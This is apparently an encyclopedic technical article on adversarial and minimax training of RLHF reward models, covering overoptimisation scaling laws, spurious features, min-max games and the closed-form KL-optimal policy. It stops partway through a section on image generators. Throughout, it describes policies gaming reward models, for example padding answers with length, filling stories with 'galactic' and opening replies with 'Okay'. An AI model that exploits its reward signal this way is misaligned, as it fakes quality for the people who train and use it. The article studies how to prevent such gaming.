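# Adversarial and minimax training of reward models, and robustness to spurious features

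## Reward models, overoptimisation and spurious features

Adversarial training of reward models is a family of methods for making reward models harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that raises its score far enough will do so partly by exploiting the reward model's errors. Adversarial methods use a policy to find those errors while the reward model can still learn from them.

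For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use verifiable rewards instead of reward models of this kind. A program checks the answer or runs tests on the code, and models can be trained on these rewards for much longer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that preference-based reward models remain valuable for work such as counselling or fiction, where no program can check a response and no written list of criteria captures everything that makes it good.

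### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

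$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, an average over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair with equal scores has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding a hundred points to every response to a given prompt does not change it, and a raw score means nothing by itself. The loss also has no term for text outside the dataset, so the score such text receives depends on how the network happens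 to extrapolate.

### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling: draw $n$ responses from a language model, score them all, keep the highest. It leaves the model's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so that high-scoring responses become more probable in the first place. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

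where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, takes the policy's own responses and averages the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy does. A policy that confined itself to the top-scoring thousandth of the reference policy's responses, without otherwise changing their proportions, would have a KL of log 1000, or 6.9. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable.

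The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy is given by a standard formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1000$. Researchers can therefore plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning against KL on the same axis, but the comparison is loose because reinforcement learning typically requires far more KL for the same improvement.

### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward test

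Overoptimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Many papers call it reward hacking. It is expensive to study because the policy keeps changing, and each measurement of true quality needs new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judgements with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

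Gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested its predictions with 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b \log d)$ instead. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. More preference data also raised gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

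In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as ending training early would have done. They caution that this finding may depend on training settings. Still, it is a reason to work on the reward model itself and not only on the penalty.

Collecting more preferences is the obvious alternative, but reward improves slowly as data is added. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-reward test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form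 explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The paper's theoretical model suggests why growth is slow. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and if the quality of responses is normally distributed, the best of $2M$ draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. The experiments selected among ready-made responses and did not train a policy, so the law has yet to be tested under reinforcement learning.

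Overoptimisation also occurs in models larger than the small ones studied in 2022. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps against a reward model for creative writing. The trained model's score on an outside writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, while the reward rose throughout. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a parallel run on clinical counselling, about 60% of replies eventually opened with "Okay". Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs.

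### Spurious features

What does a policy exploit when this happens? Often it is a spurious feature, a property of a response that moves its score without making the response better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the idea a precise form, which they take from earlier work on causality. Let $Z$ be the suspect property, length for example, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

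$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A reward model that fails this condition for length gives different scores to two versions of an answer that differ only in length and in whatever the change in length causes. The definition does not specify which properties should be irrelevant, so someone has to decide. Extra words that add information are not a defect, and a user who asked for a table has good reason to prefer formatting.

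Wrong scores come about in two ways, and the remedies differ enough that it pays to keep them apart.

An off-data error is a wrong score on a kind of response that the preference data hardly contains. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found well-known reward models that gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt or lacked punctuation, though no annotator had taught them to. Human-written and model-written answers nearly always have punctuation, so the Bradley-Terry loss never penalised its absence. Optimisation makes such gaps matter because it moves the policy towards regions of the output space that are weakly represented in the reward model's training data, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

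An in-data shortcut is a spurious feature that correlates with being preferred in the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting cues and sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) as common examples. In these cases the reward model accurately learns a biased preference. For example, if annotators who see two equally good answers pick the longer one 70% of the time, the loss on those pairs is lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher, so a reward model without the bias would have a higher loss. More pairs from the same annotators would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, which is why Wang, Zhao and colleagues class this error as irreducible by data or model size.

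A reward model may also learn to favour length when annotators care only about how informative an answer is, if informative answers happen to be long. Gao and colleagues describe this case, in which the proxy uses length as a stand-in for informativeness and selection then produces long answers that are no better. Data can help here if it contains enough pairs in which the longer answer is not the more informative one. Small datasets also contain chance correlations that would disappear with more pairs. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) claim that their adversarially derived method prevents overfitting to "certain spurious features". They seem to mean something like these chance correlations, since they expect the method to help most when data is scarce or contains wrong labels. Their claim does not automatically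 extend to a preference for length that the annotators really have.

Extreme length is hard to classify as either an in-data shortcut or an off-data error. Suppose the answers in a preference dataset run from 50 to 400 words, the longer answer in a pair tends to win, and a policy trained on the resulting reward model starts to write 3,000-word answers. This looks like an in-data shortcut because the cause lies in the data, but it also looks like an off-data error because no annotator saw a 3,000-word answer. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both mechanisms. The classification is easier if the labels apply to particular wrong scores and not to features. The score of the 3,000-word answer is an off-data error. A few pairs in which annotators reject such an answer would correct it, and an adversary that looks for high-scoring, unusual text could supply those pairs. If a 400-word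 answer outscores an equally good 300-word one, that is an in-data shortcut, and it would remain after that correction. How far the trend extends beyond the data also depends on the model. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly on length.

The "Okay" replies fit neither label well. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others open the same way. The problem is in the policy's distribution as a whole, and it can arise even if no single score is badly wrong.

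### Measures of robustness

Experiments on robustness rely on four kinds of measurement, and a method can do well on one of them and show nothing on another.

The easiest test to run measures accuracy on unfamiliar preference sets, meaning how often the reward model gives the preferred response a higher score when the prompts and responses come from a different source than its training data. Yang and colleagues, for example, train on one large collection and test on others, including HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. High accuracy is evidence that the reward model has learned something general about preferences. It is weaker evidence about how the reward model will perform during optimisation, because a test set contains ordinary responses and a policy moves away from them as it trains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a shift between two distributions. And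 if the annotators of the new set also like long answers, a reward model can raise its accuracy by favouring length.

Studies disagree somewhat about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its performance under optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, accuracy predicts best-of-n performance well but is necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, reward models' rankings on two older test sets had a correlation of only 0.09 with their rankings by best-of-n results. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on some 30,000 original pairs plus about 15,000 new ones meant to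 counter the habits their policy had exploited. A new policy also overoptimised the retrained model, but mostly through different habits. Test accuracy barely reflected this change, rising only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

Gold-reward curves measure overoptimisation most directly because they track quality throughout optimisation, but they are only as reliable as the gold model. They will show the damage if a proxy learns a shortcut that the gold model does not share. But if the gold model itself favours long answers, padding will count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people actually intend as the main limitation of their set-up. Studies without a gold model use outside benchmarks or a language model as judge, which have their own biases.

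Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the reward model to prefer the worse of two responses. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reward model ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ while the gold model, or a human or model judge, ranks them the other way. Similar responses can meet this condition by chance, so their synthetic experiments also use a stricter one, which requires the reward model to score $y_1$ above the average ordinary response and the gold score to be nearly two standard deviations below average. A high rate proves that the reward model has exploitable errors that an attacker can find, but a rate of zero doesn't rule them out, because a different attacker might succeed. The measure works better for off-data errors, where the bad response is plainly bad, than for slightly padded answers, on which judges might disagree.

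The most direct test for in-data shortcuts is to change only a response's style and measure how the score changes. A researcher has a language model rewrite a response with one property altered, then compares the two scores, which applies the counterfactual definition directly. However, the rewrite may change other things too. In an example from *RATE* (2024), an instruction to make a favourable film review unfavourable also turned a "However" into a "Moreover". *RATE* therefore has the rewrite rewritten back and compares the two rewritten versions, so that both contain the rewriter's habits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has language models grade whether each edit leaves the remaining content alone. Length is especially hard to isolate, since halving an answer without losing content is often impossible. The method also tests only the properties that researchers think to name, so a reward model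 can pass tests for length, lists and flattery while a policy finds an untested feature that it rewards, such as the word "galactic".

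## The game between a reward model and a policy

In adversarial training, the reward model has to fit the recorded preferences and also leave a policy as little as possible to exploit. This is a min-max problem, or a game between two players with opposed aims. Yang and colleagues state it in its simplest form:

$$\min_{r}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \gamma\,\max_{\pi} J(r,\pi)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $J$ is the usual KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective, averaged over prompts, and $\gamma > 0$ weights the second term, the adversarial term. One player controls the reward model's scores and the other controls the policy. For a given reward model, the inner maximum is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could obtain. This inner problem has an exact solution, so the game can be played without training a second language model.

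Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the data contain a single comparison, in which an annotator preferred $a$ to $b$. Ordinary training has produced a score of 2 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and, by an accident of extrapolation, 5 for $c$. The preference loss is 0.13. If the KL penalty is negligible, the best policy always produces $c$, for a value of 5. Lowering $c$ to 2 reduces the best value to 2 and leaves the preference loss unchanged, because $c$ appears in no comparison. To reduce the best value further, the reward model would have to lower $a$ as well. If $b$ stays fixed, moving $a$ from 2 to 1 raises the preference loss from 0.13 to 0.31. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the adversarial term falls by only 0.1, so the penalty for lowering the preferred response outweighs the reduction in the adversarial term.

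The score of $c$ was an error outside the preference data, and the game corrected it without raising the preference loss. Shortcuts within the data are harder to remove, because they lower that loss just as real merits do. The adversarial term may slightly shrink the rewards for both length and accuracy, but it cannot selectively remove the spurious reward for length.

### Why the scores need a baseline

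The example left out another way to lower the objective, which is to lower $a$, $b$ and $c$ together. Subtracting 100 from every score for a prompt leaves the preference loss at 0.13 but lowers every policy's value by 100, and so lowers the objective by $100\gamma$. Subtracting more lowers it further, so the objective has no minimum, and a training run that followed it could keep lowering all the scores without ever correcting $c$. Limiting the range of scores would stop this, but only once the scores had reached the bottom of the range. The flaw does not undermine Yang and colleagues' experiments, because they used the game to motivate a different loss and did not optimise the game directly.

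Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid the problem by measuring rewards relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, a fixed distribution of responses:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

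Adding a constant to every score now raises both expectations equally, so the constant cancels. Liu and colleagues justify the subtraction on statistical grounds, since comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards.

The subtraction also bounds the objective below. The policy player can always copy the baseline, which cancels the two expectations and leaves only the KL penalty. The adversarial term is therefore at least $-\gamma\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the preference loss is at least zero. If rewards were unbounded, the objective might approach its lowest value without reaching it, just as the Bradley-Terry loss on a single pair approaches zero as the reward gap grows. Liu and colleagues' theory rules this out by restricting rewards to a fixed range.

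The choice of baseline affects what the reward model learns. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy against the current scores. If the score of one response $y$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expression that $\gamma$ multiplies changes by

$$\varepsilon\,\big(\pi^*(y\mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The policy also readjusts, but this has no first-order effect because it already maximised its objective. Minimising the adversarial term therefore lowers the scores of responses that the best policy produces more often than the baseline does, and raises the scores of those it produces less often. This effect disappears when the two distributions match. With the reference policy as baseline, they match only when all its responses have equal scores, so the adversarial term pushes the reward model towards scoring them equally. With the preferred responses as baseline, the term raises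 their scores relative to the alternatives.

Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments. Their theory requires only that the preference data cover the baseline, which preferred responses easily satisfy. But these responses also contain any spurious features that helped them get chosen. If the preferred responses in a dataset are mostly long, this baseline does not particularly discourage the reward model from rewarding length.

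### Which player moves first

In the min-max form, the reward model comes first and the policy responds to it. Liu and colleagues start from the opposite order, $\max_\pi \min_r$ of the same expression, where the inner minimum finds the reward model that makes a given policy look worst while still fitting the data reasonably well. The solution is a policy that performs acceptably even under an unfavourable reading of the preferences. Liu and colleagues prove their performance guarantee for this max-min version, but the min-max version is much easier to compute, so they need to know when the two agree.

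The value of the game can depend on which player moves first. Suppose a policy must produce either $c$ or $d$, neither of which appears in the data, and only two reward models are available. The first gives $c$ a score of 1 and $d$ a score of 0, and the second does the reverse. Both fit the preference data equally well, and for simplicity we omit the KL penalty and baseline. If the policy moves first, it does best by producing each response half the time, which guarantees an expected score of 0.5 under either reward model. If the reward model moves first, the policy produces whichever response scores 1. The value of the game is then 1, but the resulting policy would score 0 if the other reward model were correct.

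A third reward model that gave both responses 0.5 would close this gap, because the reward player could then hold every policy to 0.5. Liu and colleagues' main condition generalizes this repair. For any two reward models in the permitted class and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of the other two's objectives, against every policy at once. This property, which they call "convex-like", holds whenever the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear functions of fixed features and functions whose steepness stays below a fixed bound both form convex classes.

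Liu and colleagues also assume that the reward class is compact, which roughly means that it contains the limits of its reward models and that their scores are bounded. The policy player may choose any distribution over the responses that the reference policy can produce, so averages of allowed policies are also allowed. The objective is concave in the policy because expected reward is linear and the KL penalty is convex. Under these conditions, Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem implies that the two orders have the same value.

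Equal values alone would not give the right policy. Against the averaged reward model in the example, every policy scores 0.5, including one that always produces $c$ and would do badly if $c$ turns out to be bad. With the KL penalty and a reference policy that produces $c$ and $d$ equally often, an even split is the only best response, because any departure incurs a penalty without increasing the reward. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy against the min-max reward model also solves the max-min problem, because the KL-penalised problem has a unique solution.

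Neural networks do not in general meet the convexity condition. Averaging the scores of two networks gives a valid reward function, but a network of the same size usually cannot compute it exactly, and averaging their weights generally gives a different function. A network twice as wide could compute the average, so the gap between the max-min and min-max values may be small for large models, but the theorem does not bound it. Without the condition, the only guarantee is that the max-min value is no higher than the min-max value, and the policy trained against the min-max reward model may lack the caution that the theory predicts. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best reward model within the class.

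### Where the game comes from

The best-known precursor is the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. In 2016 Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in generative adversarial imitation learning. Their discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, and the learner is trained to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. They derived the method from a game in which a reward function is chosen to score the expert above the learner. Liu and colleagues' objective has nearly the same structure, with the baseline policy in place of the expert, the preference loss in place of a generic restriction on the reward function, and the KL penalty in place of a bonus for randomness in the learner's behaviour.

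Also in 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested "adversarial reward functions" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a defence against reward hacking. An ordinary reward function stays fixed while the agent searches for its weaknesses. Under their proposal, the reward function would also be an agent, and would look for situations that the learner rates highly but a human would rate poorly. Human judgement therefore determines which high scores are wrong. The games described so far have no such check during training, and treat a high score as suspect if the preference data do not support it.

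*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) applied the generative adversarial idea to a language model (the policy) and its reward model, to keep the reward model useful as the policy's responses drift away from the original training data. The policy is trained to raise its expected reward. The reward model is trained to widen the score gap between "golden" responses, which serve as examples of good answers, and the policy's own responses. One KL term keeps the policy near the reference policy, and another keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference data. The two models take turns, each training for one epoch while the other's weights stay fixed.

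This procedure lets the reward model adapt to new outputs without new annotations, but it assumes that the golden response is better than the policy's. That is probably true early in training. Once the policy can write answers as good as the golden ones, the procedure trains the reward model to penalise good answers, or to rely on stylistic differences that show only where a response came from. The human preference data limit this damage only where they contain comparable responses.

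Training the reward model and the policy in turns may also fail to converge. In the example with $c$ and $d$, a reward model that scores $c$ highly leads the policy to produce $c$. The reward model then switches to favouring $d$, the policy switches to producing $d$, and the cycle repeats. Generative adversarial networks are known for this behaviour.

### The 2026 account of learned proxies

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat reward hacking as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent optimises against any learned stand-in for reality. Their main subject is simulators, models that predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. For a reward model $\hat r$ and true reward $r^*$, their objective becomes

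$$\min_{\hat r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(r^*) - V_\pi(\hat r)\big|$$

where $V_\pi$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The adversary here looks for the policy whose value the reward model misjudges most, in either direction. Liu and colleagues' adversary looks only for high learned reward. A reward model that underrates an excellent but unusual answer does badly on Dann and colleagues' objective, while the earlier games may actively push it towards that mistake.

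The drawback is that $r^*$ is unknown, so Dann and colleagues propose a loop for language models: train a reward model on all the preferences so far, train a policy to maximise it, show the policy's outputs to people, add their corrections to the data and repeat. They suggest that iterative RLHF has arguably been an attempt to solve their objective all along, but the match is looser than that. A policy that maximises the learned reward will find answers that the reward model overrates, but nothing in its training pushes it towards answers that the reward model underrates. Preferences also do not determine the zero point of $r^*$ for each prompt, so the absolute difference needs a baseline, as the earlier objective did.

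Dann and colleagues tested their method only on simulated physical systems and left language models to future work. On five control tasks, they began with data that under-represented difficult situations such as collisions and ground contact. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, their method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In the pendulum task, error in the difficult regions more than halved, but the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076. As intended, the model's capacity had shifted to where mistakes mattered most, so average accuracy can get worse while robustness improves.

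They also address cycling. If each player's average regret goes to zero, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, the averages of their strategies over time approach an equilibrium. In the example with $c$ and $d$, the alternating reward models average to 0.5 for each response. The proof relies on the payoff being convex in the simulator's predictions. The payoff need not be convex in a neural network's weights, so the experiments are better evidence about practice. For a simulated hopping robot, limiting each adversarially selected example to three times its normal weight gave an error of 0.077 in the difficult regions. A limit of ten gave 0.119, with much more variation between runs, and ordinary training gave 0.140.

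### Other games called adversarial

Several other methods are also called adversarial training. In the most familiar one, an attacker changes an input slightly, for example by swapping a word, and the model learns to give the same output as before. That attacker must stay close to an existing example. A policy playing against a reward model can write anything the reference policy might produce, with a penalty that depends on how improbable the text is, so it can produce text unlike anything in the preference data.

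The adversary may also write the prompts. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), one language model writes prompts on which another earns low rewards, with a bonus for variety so that it does not keep targeting the same weakness. This can improve a policy's answers to difficult prompts, but it does not correct the reward model's errors, because the reward model only scores the answers.

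An adversarial head is a small classifier inside the reward model. It learns to predict a feature, such as length, from the model's internal representation, while the model learns to make that prediction fail. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe a related use of the technique in CausalRM, a reward model that separates factors tied to real preference from confounders such as verbosity. Because the classifier is trained for accurate prediction rather than high reward, it can target a shortcut in the data that a policy trained to maximize reward would not exploit.

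Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy to perform well across a set of possible environments or rewards. Dann and colleagues call this the inverse of their own problem, because it produces a robust policy while theirs produces a robust model, and they expect the results to differ in general. Liu and colleagues' theorem describes a special case in which the two problems share a solution. The theorem applies because both players in their game compete over the same quantity, the learned reward minus its penalties, and because the preference loss replaces a fixed set of permitted rewards.

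## The best policy under a KL penalty, in closed form

For fixed rewards, the policy player does best by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of that response's reward, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. This policy's value also has a closed form, so the game reduces to a single minimisation over reward models.

### Deriving the optimum

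Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation. The policy player chooses probabilities $\pi(y)$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes only a few lines. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

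$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one. Their actual sum is called the partition function, $Z$, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the optimised policy $\pi^*$:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

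Replacing each denominator with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, its value is $\beta \log Z$, and any other policy falls short of that value by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

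The proof assumes that $Z$ is finite, which bounded rewards guarantee, and that the policy can be any distribution. A real language model has limited capacity and its training rarely reaches the optimum, so $\beta \log Z$ is an upper bound on the KL-penalised reward that training can achieve. An adversarial term based on this bound assumes a stronger adversary than any policy developers will train.

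Liu and colleagues substitute this value into their game, which becomes

$$\min_{r}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big]\Big\}$$

The objective no longer contains the trained policy, only the fixed baseline policy, so gradient descent has no second player to cycle with. The term $\beta \log Z$ is convex in the scores because it is a maximum of expressions that are linear in them, and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores too. If the reward model were a table of scores, gradient descent could not get stuck in a poor local minimum. A neural network has no such guarantee, because its scores depend nonlinearly on its weights.

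### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy produces $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3. At $\beta = 1$ the terms of $Z$ are $0.4e = 1.09$, $0.4$ and $0.2e^3 = 4.02$, which add up to 5.50. Dividing each term by 5.50 gives the optimised policy's probabilities, and the logarithm of 5.50 gives its value under the KL-penalised objective.

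| $\beta$ | $\pi^*(a)$ | $\pi^*(b)$ | $\pi^*(c)$ | Value $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.84 |

At $\beta = 1$ the optimised policy has an average reward of 2.39 and a KL penalty of 0.68. A policy that always produced $c$ would have a reward of 3 but a penalty of $\log 5 = 1.61$, for a value of only 1.39. The reference policy has an average reward of 1 and no penalty.

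As $\beta$ goes to zero, the value approaches 3, the highest reward among responses that the reference policy can produce. As $\beta$ grows, the value falls towards the reference policy's average of 1. For large $\beta$ it is close to that average plus the variance of the rewards divided by $2\beta$, which at $\beta = 10$ is $1 + 1.2/20 = 1.06$. If the reference policy also serves as the baseline, the average cancels, so the adversarial term is roughly a penalty on the variance of the scores.

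*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), on reward models that score the steps of a solution, uses the closed form to argue that a KL-penalised generator cannot collapse onto a few outputs. Its reasoning is that the optimised policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. This is true, but the probability can be tiny when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy would produce $b$ about twice in ten trillion attempts.

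### Which scores the adversarial term lowers

The effect of a single score on the best policy's value also follows directly from $Z$. Only one term of $Z$ contains $r(y)$, so

$$\frac{\partial\,(\beta\log Z)}{\partial r(y)} = \beta\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big) = \pi^*(y)$$

The derivative of the value with respect to a response's score is that response's probability under the optimised policy. In the example at $\beta = 1$, raising the score of $c$ from 3 to 3.1 raises the value by 0.074, close to the derivative's estimate of 0.073.

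These derivatives sum to one across all responses, so minimising $\beta \log Z$ puts a fixed total amount of downward pressure on the scores, divided among responses according to their probability under the optimised policy. At $\beta = 1$, $c$ receives 73% of the pressure, although the reference policy produces it only 20% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, its share is 96%. The share shrinks as the score of $c$ falls. Once the score reaches 1, the share at $\beta = 1$ is 27%.

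The downward push on $c$'s score is the same whether or not that score is accurate, so only the preference loss and the baseline can keep the score of an excellent answer high.

A neural network shares its weights across responses, so lowering one score moves others too. By the chain rule, with $\theta$ for the weights,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\beta\log Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(y)\big]$$

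Samples from the optimised policy would therefore be enough to train against it, even if nobody knew the value of $Z$.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

For $c$ at $\beta = 1$, the log ratio is $\log(0.73/0.2) = 1.29$, and adding 1.71 recovers the reward of 3. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this inversion to train language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss on a pair is then

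$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training. This method is known as DPO. Every quantity in the loss is a probability that a language model can compute for a given text.

Rewards can be written this way by subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from every score for a prompt, which makes the new partition function equal to one and leaves the predicted preferences and the optimised policy unchanged. In the example, the scores become −0.71, −1.71 and 1.29. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy can produce every response, each set of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt contains exactly one reward of this form. A language model therefore defines a reward function for which it is the optimised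 policy.

In a summarisation test with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But DPO uses the closed form only to fit preferences. Its loss has no adversarial term, so a response that appears in no preference pair can still gain probability by accident. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimisation would appear in DPO, and the 2024 study of direct alignment took up that question.

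### When the formula amplifies a scoring error

The partition function also cancels when we compare the probabilities of two responses. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the resulting ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

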